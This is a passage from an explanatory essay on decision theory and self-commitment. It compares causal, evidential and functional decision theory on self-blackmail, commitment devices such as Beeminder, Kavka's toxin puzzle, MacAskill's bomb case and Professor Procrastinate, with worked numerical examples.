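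Followers of CDT and EDT pay, because once they receive the demand, paying loses them $1,000 and refusing loses them $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this and targets them. A follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the letter, because when she imagines refusing, she also imagines the blackmailer predicting it and leaving her alone. Soares and Fallenstein had already used blackmail to argue for updateless choice in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015).

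The refusal depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. If she wrongly threatens 0.09 per cent of those who would refuse, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. At 0.11 per cent refusing would cost $1,100, and a follower of FDT would pay. (The paper prints 0.011 per cent, which must be a slip.)

Writing an entry in the file is like starting the blackmailer's program. The commander cannot easily withdraw the entry afterwards, and if the commanded part disobeys, the file loses its power for both. Publication would likewise hurt the blackmailer as much as her victim, so she and the commander both have a reason to predict the response before making a demand.

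A more important difference is that the commander threatens to take away the file itself. This threat can work only if the commanded part values the file, since otherwise it would be glad to lose it. It may well value the file, because work that is unpleasant when it comes due can look worthwhile in advance. Suppose tonight's entry is worth −3 to the commanded part, but ten later entries each look worth 1 to it now. If it follows FDT, it does not consider disobeying only tonight, because the same reasoning would lead it to disobey each later entry when it came due. Obeying every entry is worth 10 − 3 = 7 and disobeying every entry is worth 0, so it obeys. It would also have agreed to the arrangement beforehand.

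People often call a proposal a threat if the recipient would prefer to be left alone, and an offer otherwise. By this test, tonight's entry and the ten later ones are together an offer. But once the commanded part values the file, the commander can use it to extract other things. Suppose the file is worth 20 to the commanded part, and the commander adds an entry demanding a weekend of work, which is a loss of 8 for the commanded part and has no benefit to it even in the long run. A commanded part that follows CDT does the work, because losing 8 is better than losing 20. One that follows FDT considers whether the commander would have written the entry if it had expected a refusal. Let *e* be the probability that the commander would have.

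Obeying: −8

Refusing: −20*e*

Refusing is better when *e* is below 0.4. This threshold is high because the threatened loss is only two and a half times the demand, instead of a thousand times. The commander can therefore be a far worse predictor than the blackmailer and still give the commanded part a reason to refuse.

Many people who make resolutions hardly predict at all. They write down what they would like to do and assume they will do it. When *e* is close to 1, refusing does nothing to prevent such entries, and a follower of FDT does the weekend's work like everyone else. A careless commander is thus harder to deter than a perceptive one. A commander might even ignore refusals on purpose, as a blackmailer might commit to carrying out his threats whatever his victims have resolved. FDT has no agreed account of which side gives way when each tries to commit first.

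It is also hard for a person to tell the two kinds of entry apart in her own file. When she is tired, she can easily persuade herself that tonight's run brings her nothing and call her refusal a matter of principle. But the parts of one person share a body and a future, so the benefits of work usually reach the part that did it. Most entries that look like extortion to a tired person are probably cases of ordinary temptation. Readers who accept MacAskill's objection to FDT will reject the whole argument for refusing, because the entry is already in the file and disobeying it will certainly leave the agent worse off than obeying.

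A follower of CDT could also protect herself by making it worse for herself to give in. Pruss (2015), in *Blackmail, promises and self-punishment*, imagines Patrick, who would be better off if blackmailers knew that he would refuse. A policy of refusal does not help him, because he would do better to drop it once someone blackmails him. Pruss therefore gives him the power to lower the value he places on an outcome, but never to raise it again. Patrick could promise never to negotiate with blackmailers, or build a robot that zaps him painfully if he gives in. Blackmailers who can predict him then leave him alone, so Pruss concludes that even a perfectly rational agent can have good reason to arrange punishments for himself.

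The owner of a file could copy Patrick by writing in it that she will never obey an entry that requires more than two hours' work a day. An excessive entry would then break her record whether she obeyed it or not, so the commander would gain nothing by writing one. But her penalty is less secure than Patrick's, because she may later persuade herself that the rule did not apply, while he cannot restore the value he has removed.

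### The commander's ignorance

Obedience is useful only if the commander's plans are good. Ziz objected that no one can lead well from a distance alone, because some concerns are visible only up close. In her example, a graduate student who cannot make himself do what his adviser asked may have discovered that the adviser, or graduate school itself, is bad for him. Ziz had been in this position and had mistaken it for procrastination. After the file failed, she constantly had to make hard decisions, and she thought her decisions improved.

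Taylor makes a similar point about New Year's resolutions. Someone who resolves in January to exercise hard twice a week has usually thought little about it and does not know how busy the year will be. By the fourth week they may have good reasons to stop, but feel they shouldn't consider those reasons because they gave their word. Taylor has repeatedly lost enthusiasm for shared projects and quit. At the time she struggled to say what was wrong with the project, but a year later she could easily explain why quitting had been right.

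Her experience fits the idea that a commitment can suppress useful information, though people also find good reasons for past decisions because they want to have been right. It is at least as common to make the opposite mistake and abandon a commitment without having learned anything new. In the example of hyperbolic discounting from the first section, the woman on Wednesday knew nothing more about exercise than before, but rest was closer. Defenders of commitment devices think the self facing an immediate temptation usually has the impaired judgement, though some allow that this may vary from person to person.

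Requiring notice to cancel can distinguish the two cases. A week before the planned exercise, the woman values resting at 50/8, or 6.3, and exercising at 100/11, or 9.1, so she would not cancel then. The student with the bad adviser would still want to leave if he had to decide a week or a month ahead. A commitment that can be cancelled only with a week's notice would therefore hold her to the exercise but allow him to leave.

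### Buying back in

Beeminder, a service through which people stake money on their goals, lets users drop a goal, but the change takes effect only after a week. In a 2022 blog post on whether the service is self-blackmail, Beeminder quoted a user who argued that it blocks only extremely short-term thinking, and so brings behaviour closer to a person's deeper values.

Beeminder also lets people fail more than once. In 2012, by its own account, a user's first attempt was free and the second put $5 at risk. After each further failure, the company encouraged but did not require her to pledge more. Someone with 50 commitments, each of which she keeps with probability 0.98, should expect to fail once and pay once. With the file, she would have a 64 per cent chance of at least one failure, after which none of her commitments would hold any power. The payment also limits how much she has to give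 up to keep a commitment. If she is ill and would give far more than $5 to stay in bed, she can pay the $5 and stay there.

A single failure can still end Beeminder's power, because users often have to report their own results. Ziz pointed out that if a user lies, either the lie destroys Beeminder's power over her or she learns that lying has no consequences, in which case Beeminder had no power anyway. Taylor thinks the arrangement can still outlast the original file, since lying to Beeminder is psychologically harder than breaking a private commitment. Honest reporting also takes much less effort than exercise, so a user may manage it with the 99.9 per cent reliability that a long record requires. Taylor's commitment to recording her nicotine use has the same advantage.

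Ziz considered Beeminder far better designed than the file but still harmful. In her view, people who arrange to lose money if they disobey are practising being blackmailed, and are losing the habit of asking what they want now and how to get it. One user Beeminder quoted replied that school grades, library late fees and parking tickets would then be blackmail too. FDT supports this reply in part. A library fines everyone who returns a book late, however it expects them to respond, so a borrower cannot avoid the fine by being the sort of person who would refuse to pay it. But a Beeminder user chooses her penalty with her own response in mind, so her case is more like the commander's.

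Most of those who answered the charge were satisfied customers, and the company admitted that it might be in an echo chamber. Other people's experience is more mixed. One LessWrong user had finished five dreaded tasks with such services but avoided using them for long-term goals, suspecting that coercion would make the opposing subagents resist harder. That worry makes sense if those subagents learn from how the rest of the person treats them. A reader of Taylor's post was more pessimistic and said that nobody wins a fight against themselves. He had watched many people reach the point where basic chores felt extremely hard, and he thought external pressure worked better when it really was external, such as pressure from a parent.

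### Betting on one's own conduct

Taylor recommends looking for decisions that make sense only if one will later act in a certain way. For example, someone who expects to do resistance training twice a week for a year might buy equipment for a home gym, which is worth buying only if she does train. Before buying it, she should ask whether she expects to follow through if she buys it, and whether, if she does follow through, she will prefer the overall result to what she would otherwise have had.

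Suppose the equipment costs $600 and is worth $1,000 to her if she uses it regularly, and nothing if she does not. If *p* is the probability that she will use it given that she buys it, she should buy when

1,000*p* − 600 > 0, that is, when *p* > 0.6.

Answering Taylor's two questions can lead to a different decision than calculating the expected value. At a *p* of 0.55, the woman expects to use the gym and would be pleased with the result if she did, but the purchase loses $50 on average. If the equipment cost $300, she should buy it even at a *p* of 0.4, when she does not expect to use it. Taylor allows for this second case by accepting that someone who answers no may still go ahead because the expected value is good.

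Taylor counts the possible waste of $600 only as a cost, although many people buy exercise equipment partly because they hope guilt over the waste will drive them to use it. Suppose guilt would raise *p* from 0.55 to 0.65, but an unused gym would also make the woman feel bad to the value of $200. The higher *p* would justify the purchase if we ignored the bad feeling. Including it brings the total to 650 − 600 − 0.35 × 200, or −$20, so she would do better not to buy the equipment.

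She must also estimate *p* for herself, not for buyers in general. If most people who buy home gyms use them, that may be because they were already keen on exercise. Buying a gym would then be a sign of keenness, as smoking is a sign of the lesion in the smoking lesion problem, but it would not make a reluctant person keen. The purchase can change her behaviour in two other ways: it saves her a journey, and it may lead her and her friends to think of her as someone who exercises. Taylor finds this effect on self-image hard to model and advises against buying things for show to produce it.

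This kind of bet does not precommit the woman to training, because the $600 is gone whether she trains or not. On Wednesday she values rest at 50 and exercise at 25, so a home gym changes her choice only if its convenience is worth more than 25 to her that evening. If it is worth 10, she should foresee that she will stay on the sofa, answer no to the first question and save her money. The method then prevents a bad purchase but does not get her to exercise.

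Taylor sees more use for enforceable promises between people. A car rental company and its customer could in theory trust each other because each understood how the other reasons, but she thinks a contract takes much less effort than the computation this would require. Bets can sometimes replace promises here too. Two people who hope to live together for a long time might take out a shared mortgage, which makes sense only if they stay together. If they separate, they lose money but haven't broken a promise.

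One of Taylor's readers felt that a gym membership was also a form of blackmail, though a milder one, and that a home gym was "a kind of financial blackmail". He suspected that people buy memberships to signal their commitment to themselves, enjoy the feeling of having committed, and are as lazy as before the next day, with less money. He had heard that gyms earn much of their income from members who stay away. Taylor replied that this was why her first question mattered, since someone who doesn't expect the purchase to lead to exercise has less reason to make it.

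Another reader thought the questions helped mainly by making people imagine the future in detail, including the pain of training and the evenings when they will want to skip it. The reader who compared memberships to blackmail had tried to manage without any pressure. When he ought to do one thing and felt an urge to do another, he thought he should lie on a couch and do neither, going over his reasons until he wanted to do the first. He admitted that this took time and looked very bad to anyone watching.

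His advice about exercise was more practical. He suggested starting with body-weight exercises, or with at most $100 of equipment. If $100 of equipment would be worth $400 to the woman when used, buying it is justified if the probability *p* that she uses it is above 0.25. After a few weeks, she will have a much better estimate of whether she would use the rest.

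## The toxin puzzle and resolutions that have already paid off

A man enjoys two weeks by the sea because he firmly intends to do his tax return on the day he gets home. If he expected to put it off, he would worry the whole time. Once he is home, nothing can spoil the holiday. The return is not due for another month, and he would rather do it then. The owner of a commitment file has something to lose by skipping tonight's entry, but this man's resolution has already brought him all its benefit. It is unclear why he should keep it, or how he could have formed it if he had foreseen that he would have no reason to keep it.

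### A million dollars for an intention

The philosopher Gregory Kavka devised a purer case in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). An eccentric billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do her no lasting harm. He will pay her $1,000,000 by ten tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner will detect whether she has the intention, and she is certain it will be right. She does not have to drink the toxin to get the money, and she is free to change her mind after she is paid.

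She would happily be ill for a day for a million dollars. But she realises that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, so drinking will only make her ill. She could plan to intend tonight and change her mind in the morning, but someone with that plan does not intend to drink. At most, Kavka writes, she intends to intend. The contract also bars her from agreeing to forfeit her assets to a political party she dislikes if she fails to drink, hiring a hitman to punish her, having a hypnotist implant the intention, or arranging to forget the facts. A promise to herself would help only if she took pride in never releasing herself from such promises, and she doesn't.

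Kavka concludes that the woman cannot form the intention, or can do so only with extreme difficulty. In his view, an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for acting. The million dollars gives her a reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to actually drink. Similarly, people cannot believe something just because believing it would benefit them. So it does not help her to grit her teeth at midnight and mutter that she will drink. Kavka assumes that she will have no reason to drink in the afternoon, which some philosophers deny. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent of them.

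### Judging the whole plan

*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) starts with a story about two farmers, adapted from David Hume. The first farmer's crops ripen next week and his neighbour's a week later. Each would do better if they harvested together than alone. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so he will gain nothing by returning his neighbour's help. The neighbour knows this and does not help him, so both harvest alone.

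Gauthier thinks the first farmer has misunderstood his own reasons. In his view, we should judge a way of deliberating by how well a person's life goes when she uses it, counting the actions it makes possible as well as those it recommends. A farmer who can sincerely promise to return help gets his harvest in. He could promise sincerely and later break his word, but he cannot plan to do both, because the promise would then be insincere. The best plan open to him therefore includes helping his neighbour. In general, Gauthier holds that a person should keep a commitment if keeping it leaves her better off than if she had never made one. The woman with a million dollars and a day's illness is better off than if she had refused the offer, so Gauthier thinks she should drink, and he calls it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

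McClennen reaches a similar conclusion through his theory of resolute choice. Johanna Thoma explains in her chapter *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality* (2017) that, on his theory, a person has reason to carry out a plan if it turns out at least as well, by her preferences at every stage, as choosing afresh each time. The woman meets this standard because at midnight, in the afternoon and a week later, she prefers being rich after a day's illness to being neither rich nor ill.

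Both arguments compare drinking with never getting the money. By the afternoon that comparison can seem irrelevant, because the money is in the bank and she can keep it without getting sick. A defender of resolute choice has to explain why she should drink anyway. Gauthier's explanation is that nobody who planned to skip the toxin could have gotten the money, which is true, but she already has the money and can still choose not to drink.

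### Regret and credibility

*Strength of Will*, a lecture handout (Holton 2009), sets out the philosopher Michael Bratman's view. Bratman accepts that a person should not form an intention if she believes that she ought to abandon it when the time comes. He adds a no-regret condition for deciding whether she ought to, under which she should stick to a resolution if, at the end of the plan, she would be glad to have kept it and would regret having broken it.

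Someone who resolves to watch one television episode and then get back to work usually meets Bratman's condition, because by evening she would be glad if she had stopped and sorry if she had not. The woman with the toxin does not meet it. If she drank, she would spend a day in pain and gain nothing she did not already have, and if she poured the toxin away, she would have nothing to regret. By Bratman's condition she should not drink, so she cannot rationally form the intention to drink. Gauthier notes that he and Bratman disagree about the puzzle.

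The test therefore supports ordinary resolutions without requiring anyone to drink the toxin, but it depends on the resolver's temperament. Holton describes Yuri, who loves both Tonia and Lara and vows undying commitment to whichever of them he is with. He clearly ought to choose one and stay with her. But if he is contented he will regret neither choice, and if he is discontented he will be glad of neither, so he fails the condition either way. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, counts only regret at having trusted one's own intention. This would exclude a gloomy man's general dissatisfaction, though Yuri probably no longer trusts his intentions at all.

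Ainslie thinks the woman does have something to lose. In *Can Thought Experiments Prove Anything About the Will?* (2007), he replaces the toxin with a toboggan. A mediocre actor has to play a man who is about to go down a terrifying run. He cannot fake the terror, but he would feel it if he expected to go down. The director is willing to use a stunt man for the run itself, so the actor can back out once he has played the scene. If he knows this beforehand, he will not be frightened enough. Ainslie gives the same solution as he does for temptation, which is that backing out would make the actor's next resolution to face something frightening less credible.

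On this account, drinking the toxin preserves the drinker's credibility, so even a follower of CDT drinks if she values that credibility more than a day's health. But the actor may later decide that the film set was a special case, as Ainslie concedes, and an eccentric billionaire's offer is even easier to dismiss. The account also doesn't explain why someone should drink if she will never need to make another difficult resolution. Ainslie's evidence is that his audiences feel uncomfortable with either answer until he suggests this one, but they might feel uncomfortable just because they are used to situations that recur. Ainslie himself similarly thinks that people's inclination to take one box in Newcomb's problem comes from long experience of repeated temptations.

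### What the scanner detects

Ignoring any effect on their credibility, followers of CDT don't drink the toxin because drinking has no good effects. Followers of EDT don't drink it either, because they have already seen their bank balance and drinking would only be evidence that they will have a painful day. Kavka supposes that the woman looks for evidence that past winners drank, and learns either that nobody has had the offer before or that winners drank less often than losers.

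An FDT agent's choice depends on how the scanner's result is related to her reasoning in the afternoon. Let *a* be the probability that the billionaire pays if that reasoning would lead her to drink, and *b* the probability that he pays if it would not. Suppose that the illness is as bad for her as losing $10,000, and that she would drink whether or not the money arrived.

Drinking: *a* × $1,000,000 − $10,000

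Not drinking: *b* × $1,000,000

Drinking is better when *a* − *b* > 0.01.

If the scanner works by modelling how she will reason tomorrow, *a* is close to 1 and *b* is close to 0, so she drinks, for the same reason that Parfit's hitchhiker pays his driver. She can foresee this at midnight, so she can easily form the intention. But the billionaire, unlike the driver, does not care what she does afterwards, because he is paying for the state of her brain at midnight. If a pep talk could put her in that state regardless of what she would do the next day, *a* and *b* would be equal and a follower of FDT would pour the toxin away.

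Kavka's view of intentions makes the pep talk unlikely to work. If nobody can intend an act she expects not to perform, intending involves self-prediction. A woman who predicts herself accurately, by working through how she will reason tomorrow, intends to drink only if she would. The scanner reads only tonight's state, but it also tracks tomorrow's reasoning because her intention tonight depends on her accurate prediction of that reasoning.

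Suppose her state at midnight comes from an accurate self-prediction with probability *r*, and otherwise from a mood that would be the same whatever she was going to do. Then *a* − *b* equals *r*, and an *r* of one in a hundred is enough to make drinking the better choice. Drinking can also be the better choice when the scanner is poor. Wapner (2024) models the puzzle with an imperfect detector and reports estimates that current lie detection correctly recognises both truthful and untruthful statements 70 to 80 per cent of the time. If her intentions always matched what she later did, a scanner that accurate would put *a* − *b* between 0.4 and 0.6.

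The gain and the loss are closer in size for the man with the tax return. If an untroubled holiday was worth 10 to him and doing the return now instead of next month leaves him 3 worse off, a follower of FDT in his place would do it now only if *r* is above 0.3. Plenty of people relax completely because of resolutions they later break. If he is one of them, his peace of mind did not depend on what he does now, and a follower of FDT would leave the return until next month.

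### Binding oneself and deciding well

Gauthier has another argument for drinking. In his version of the puzzle, the woman is to drink at eight in the morning. Suppose that just before midnight she could have herself strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a timed lock that releases the toxin at eight. If the billionaire accepted this as proof of her intention, the million dollars would be well worth a miserable night and a day's illness. Deciding to drink would get her the same money without the miserable night, so Gauthier thinks it must be rational too.

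However, the woman on the couch has no decision to make at eight o'clock, whereas the woman who has only made up her mind still does. In a blog post on binding in Newcomb's problem, Schwarz uses "binding", a term he takes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, for a commitment that turns one's later self into an automaton that carries out the plan without considering what it wants or knows. Before the prediction, even a follower of CDT would bind herself to taking one box, but it does not follow that someone who is still free to choose should take one box.

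Schwarz found that many of his students argued for taking only one box because committing to it makes it likely that the million is there. After some discussion, many of them agreed that the same reasoning applies when both boxes are transparent. That is a good argument for binding oneself early, but Schwarz himself would take both boxes.

He also denies that each act in the best plan must itself be best when the agent performs it. His post *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses an example of Ahmed's in which the agent's desires never change. One box is transparent and empty, and the other holds $100 if a very reliable predictor foresaw that the agent would take only that box. After choosing, but before looking inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. Betting that he was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that he was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

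| | He predicted one box | He predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet that he was right | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet that he was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Two boxes, bet that he was right | $25 | $25 |
| Two boxes, bet that he was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

A follower of CDT who could settle both choices at once would never plan to bet that the predictor was right, because the last plan always pays $50 more than the first, and the second always pays $50 more than the third. But when she comes to place the bet, she is almost certain that he was right, so she bets that he was. Schwarz doesn't think this is irrational, because she never controls both choices at once. He thinks she should treat her future acts like those of another agent. A follower of FDT has no such conflict in this case. She treats the prediction as depending on her choice, so the first plan is worth almost $125 to her,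 more than any other plan, and she is still happy to take each step when she reaches it.

The dispute affects how useful commitment devices are. Andreou suggests in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* that if rational people can be resolute, paying to penalise their own later options may be needlessly roundabout, and only irresolute people would need to do it. If Schwarz is right, even a perfectly rational person may have to pay for the couch.

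### The bomb and the theory of commitment

In MacAskill's bomb example, an agent following FDT takes the left-hand box, which has a visible bomb in it, rather than pay $100 to take the right-hand one. The example sharply separates binding from deciding. Before the predictor examines her, a policy of taking the left-hand box carries a one in a trillion trillion risk of death, while taking the right-hand box costs $100 almost every time. She would have to value her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars to prefer the right-hand policy. MacAskill could agree that she should bind herself to the left-hand box at that point, but he denies that she should still take it when she is free to choose and can see the bomb. His principle of Guaranteed Payoffs also forbids drinking the toxin, since by the afternoon the woman in the toxin puzzle is certain what each choice will bring her.

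As a compromise, some people have proposed reading FDT as a theory of what to commit to. On this reading, a person should commit as early as she can to acting, from then on, as she would have wanted to bind herself to act. If she succeeds, she will do what FDT recommends, including drinking the toxin and taking the box with the bomb. Burning to death is then a very rare bad result of a commitment that was well worth making, and nobody has to call it rational.

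Whether anyone can make such a commitment just by thinking is a psychological question. People do something like it when they tell themselves to get up early and then do, but keeping the commitment would be much harder when facing a bomb. An agent who saw the bomb would have good reason to doubt that she had succeeded. Suppose that, before seeing it, she had put the chance that she would lose her nerve at one in a billion. The predictor almost always leaves a bomb for people who will lose their nerve, but does so for others only once in a trillion trillion cases. Having seen the bomb, she should think it about a million billion times more likely that she will take the right-hand box than that she will take the left-hand one and burn, although she still has to choose after making this forecast.

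Many defenders of FDT reject the compromise because they want a theory on which the best choice and the best commitment are the same. They think that telling people to train themselves to be irrational concedes too much. They also extend Soares's reply about transparent boxes to the bomb case, arguing that an agent who is disposed to take the left-hand box and sees a bomb is far more likely to be in the predictor's simulation than to be a real victim of an error. If she is simulated, choosing the left-hand box hurts nobody and saves the real person $100. This reply is persuasive if the predictor creates a conscious copy of her, but if he can predict her without doing that, she can tell from her own terror that she is real.

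Gauthier's rule leads to a third position, which FDT's critics may find easier to accept. Burning to death leaves the agent far worse off than if she had never committed, so under his rule she may take the right-hand box. The predictor will foresee this, so she will lose $100 nearly every time she plays. She will still drink the toxin and collect her million.

This leniency does more harm in ordinary bargains. In one of Gauthier's examples, a farmer's life has a value of 5 if he harvests alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, its value is 8 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, or 6.4 on average. Gauthier's rule releases the farmer from his promise if he is unlucky. But the neighbour will help only in return for an unconditional promise, so the farmer cannot get his help and is worse off by 1.4 on average. Gauthier once held that people should honour any commitment they were rational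 to make. He gave this up because someone whose gamble has failed knows something she did not know when she took it. He still allows a person to carry out a losing commitment if it belongs to a general policy that has left her better off overall.

### When the resolver has learned something

An FDT agent does not have to ignore what she learns, because the best policy may be to drop the resolution on hearing bad news. Suppose the man comes home from his holiday to find his mother in hospital. Doing the tax return at once would now lower his utility by 30 instead of 3, and beforehand he would have put the chance of such an emergency at one in ten. Suppose his peace of mind on holiday perfectly tracked what he would do, so that an exception for emergencies would have reduced its value by a tenth.

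No exceptions: 10 − 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 30 = 4.3

An exception for emergencies: 0.9 × 10 − 0.9 × 3 = 6.3

The policy with the exception is better, so if he follows FDT he goes to the hospital. The answer changes if the anxious part of his mind cannot tell an emergency from an excuse, and would have ruined the holiday if he had been willing to make any exception. The flexible policy is then worth 0, and he does his tax return while his mother is in hospital. Gauthier's rule would release him from the resolution, because keeping it would leave him at 10 − 30 = −20, and he would have been at 0 if he had never made it. The anxious part of most people's minds can tell an emergency from an excuse, so someone who breaks a resolution for a reason he would have accepted beforehand has usually done little wrong.

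### When the resolver wants something else

The man with the tax return and the woman with the toxin want the same things throughout, but a tempted person's preferences may change. Thoma argues that this change defeats the case for resolute choice. Gauthier recommends whichever way of deliberating best serves a person's aims. Once the television viewer prefers to watch a second episode, the way of deliberating that best serves her new preference lets her watch it. So Gauthier's argument may work for the toxin puzzle but fail for the temptations that most resolutions are meant to withstand.

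Thoma also imagines someone who agrees to attend a conference in a beautiful city only because she expects to work in the evenings. When she arrives, she would rather have cocktails on the beach. Thoma compares her with a farmer who wakes from a nap to find that his neighbour has harvested half his field uninvited. Thoma does not think the farmer has a self-interested reason to help in return, even if the neighbour helped only because he expected him to. The traveller likewise never agreed to her earlier self's plan.

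A follower of FDT disagrees about the farmer, provided that the neighbour's expectation depended on how the farmer reasons. She does not think that he owes the neighbour anything. She thinks that he is better off being someone whom the neighbour would help. The same goes for the traveller if her earlier self was a good enough predictor. Suppose that, by her preferences at the conference, drinking on the beach is worth 10, working there is worth 6 and having stayed at home is worth 0. Her earlier self lets her go only if he or she predicts that she will work, and is right with probability *q* whichever way she would choose. Working is better when

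6*q* > 10(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* > 0.625.

She works although she has changed her mind about the beach, because she is still glad to have come. But suppose she had changed her mind further, and now assigned a value of 7 to having stayed at home.

Working: 6*q* + 7(1 − *q*)

Going to the beach: 7*q* + 10(1 − *q*)

The beach is now better for every value of *q*. Her earlier self's trust got her something she no longer wants, so it gives her no reason to keep the bargain. FDT therefore supports keeping a resolution after a change of mind only if the person who made it still values what the prediction brought her.

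Some changes of mind are also more superficial than they feel. In her chapter, Thoma suggests that a tempted person may be briefly confused about what she really wants. If so, she has an ordinary reason to resist and needs no bargain with her past self. The earlier preference can also be the mistaken one. In an example Thoma takes from Andreou, a well-informed woman resolves to give birth without an epidural but asks for one during labour. What she wants in labour may be a better guide to what she cares about than her resolution was. FDT gives her a reason to refuse the epidural only if she gained something she still values because she was expected to refuse it.

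## Professor Procrastinate and the choice between predicting and deciding

An editor asks Professor Procrastinate to review a new book. The professor knows the subject better than anyone else and has time to write the review. If he declines, the editor will ask somebody less expert, who will do an adequate job. If he accepts, no review will appear, because he will keep choosing to do other things even though nothing prevents him from writing it.

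The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made the professor well known in 1986. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the case to a 1978 essay by Holly Smith. The professor has to decide whether to commit himself, whereas the man with the tax return had already benefited from his resolution when he had to decide whether to keep it. The professor's answer seems to depend on a prediction of what he will later freely do.

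### Whether he should accept

Suppose the three outcomes have these values:

| What the professor does | What happens | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts and writes | An excellent review appears | 10 |
| Declines | An adequate review appears | 6 |
| Accepts and does not write | No review appears | 0 |

Actualists judge an option by what would happen if the person took it. Accepting would lead to an outcome worth 0 and declining to one worth 6, so they think the professor ought to decline. Possibilists think a person ought to do whatever is part of the best course of action open to him over the rest of his life. The professor can accept and then write, so they think he ought to accept. Both sides may agree about what he can do and what he would do, but they disagree about whether his future failings affect his present obligations.

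Possibilism can recommend an act that will lead to disaster. In a version with higher stakes, the professor is asked to comment on a student's paper, and she will kill herself if he accepts and then neglects it. Possibilists still think he ought to accept, because he could accept and do the work. They often add a conditional obligation to decline if he won't do the work. That is sensible, but he can send only one reply, and he would protect the student by following the conditional obligation.

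A friend who knew him well would also tell him to decline. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, answers that the best advice is sometimes false. If a child always does the opposite of what adults tell him, and lives depend on his turning right, they should tell him to turn left. This answer is harder to apply when the professor advises himself, because he can't usefully tell himself something he believes is false.

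Possibilism looks odd in matters of prudence too. Christopher Woodard describes Smith, who is afraid of flying. The best thing for her would be to buy a plane ticket and fly, but if she bought one she would stay at home. Buying the ticket seems foolish, just as it would be for a reluctant exerciser to buy Taylor's home gym.

Actualism seems to let people off too easily, because the professor escapes a duty by being lazy. It also gives him two obligations that he cannot fulfil together. He ought to decline, since declining beats accepting, and he ought to accept and write, since that beats everything else. The blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter's defence that if he did accept and write, accepting would no longer lead to nothing, so he would have no duty to decline. He can therefore do everything he ought to do. The defence is consistent,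 but it doesn't help a professor who is certain he won't write.

Many actualists avoid the conflict by narrowing the options. In *Probabilism*, Cohen and Timmerman call a course of action securable if the person could form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. If the professor would not write no matter what he intended today, he cannot secure writing today, so he only has to compare accepting with declining. Strotz's consistent planner narrows his options in much the same way.

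Real people are seldom certain that they will fail. If the professor would write with probability *p* after accepting, accepting is worth 10*p*, so he should accept when *p* is above 0.6. A follower of CDT would make this calculation. Its result is only as accurate as the estimate of *p*, which people often get wrong.

### Whether he may forecast his own free act

The calculation treats the professor's writing as something to forecast, like rain. Some philosophers think this misdescribes his position, because whether he writes is up to him. In Stephen White's *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning* (2020), a man who has come into money says he will probably gamble it away at the track. When his friend urges him to save it, he agrees that saving would be better, but insists that he is only predicting what he will do and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. He seems to be avoiding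 a decision that only he can make.

Berislav Marušić calls this "epistemic evasion". In *Evidence and Agency* (2015), he argues that when an act is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by considering the reasons for doing it, not by looking at our record. A smoker may therefore sincerely resolve to quit even though most people who try to quit fail. She should take the statistics as evidence of how hard quitting will be and plan accordingly.

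Marušić also argues that forecasting makes people misjudge their reasons. It seems irrational to intend something while believing that one may well not do it. But if the professor had to predict whether he would write before he could intend to, his excellent reasons for writing would count only to the extent that they made him likely to write. He would then misjudge those reasons, because a reason can be good even if it is unlikely to move a lazy man.

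White replies that the professor can predict his failure without denying responsibility for it. The professor thinks only that a decision made today would not settle what he does in June. He can add that he will be free in June and that the failure will be his own fault. His reasons for writing also still matter. White imagines a man called Green who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. Green knows that if he went in to confess, he would probably leave without a word. If a confession is worth 100 and a wasted visit makes things worse by 1, he should go in even if he has only a 5 per cent chance of confessing, because 0.05 × 100 − 0.95 × 1 is 4.05. The attempt is worthwhile despite the low chance of success because confessing is so important.

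White's position suits the professor better than Marušić's. A smoker who resolves to quit against the odds risks mainly her own disappointment, whereas the professor would risk a review that other people are counting on. Marušić is still right that a forecaster should look for the difficulty behind a bad record. If the professor always gets stuck on the opening paragraph, he can ask a colleague to help him with it, and *p* will rise.

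### Using one's weakness as an excuse

White does not think that every forecast of failure justifies settling for second best. For example, Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal a friend's embarrassing secret eventually, so he reveals it now, while it will get him a laugh. A man whose doctor has put him on a diet expects to abandon it soon, so he sees no point in refusing pizza at lunch. Both may be right that they lose little by giving in early, but they are using their weakness as an excuse to do what they wanted to do anyway.

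White contrasts them with a woman who wants to ring her mother on Mother's Day. Her calls with her mother usually go badly, and she expects to say something cruel, so she sends an email. She too settles for second best, but she does so to spare her mother's feelings, which would also have been her reason for making a kind call. Pierre's laugh was never a good enough reason to betray a friend. White therefore proposes an "anti-opportunism constraint", under which someone who settles for second best because she expects to fail may not count in its favour any advantage it also has over the best option.

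White's constraint can change the professor's answer. Suppose *p* is 0.7, so accepting is worth 7 and declining is worth 6. Accepting would also commit him to a dull party, whether or not he writes the review, and avoiding it is worth 2 to him. An ordinary calculation now puts declining at 8 and accepting at 7, so he declines. But writing the review is worth 10, so a more reliable professor would accept and put up with the party. Under the constraint, this professor may not count the party, so he ought to accept.

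The main decision theories, CDT, EDT and FDT, contain no such rule. In all three, V covers everything the agent values, including parties. White's constraint is better understood as a view about which values someone may use to excuse himself, and it is compatible with any of the three theories.

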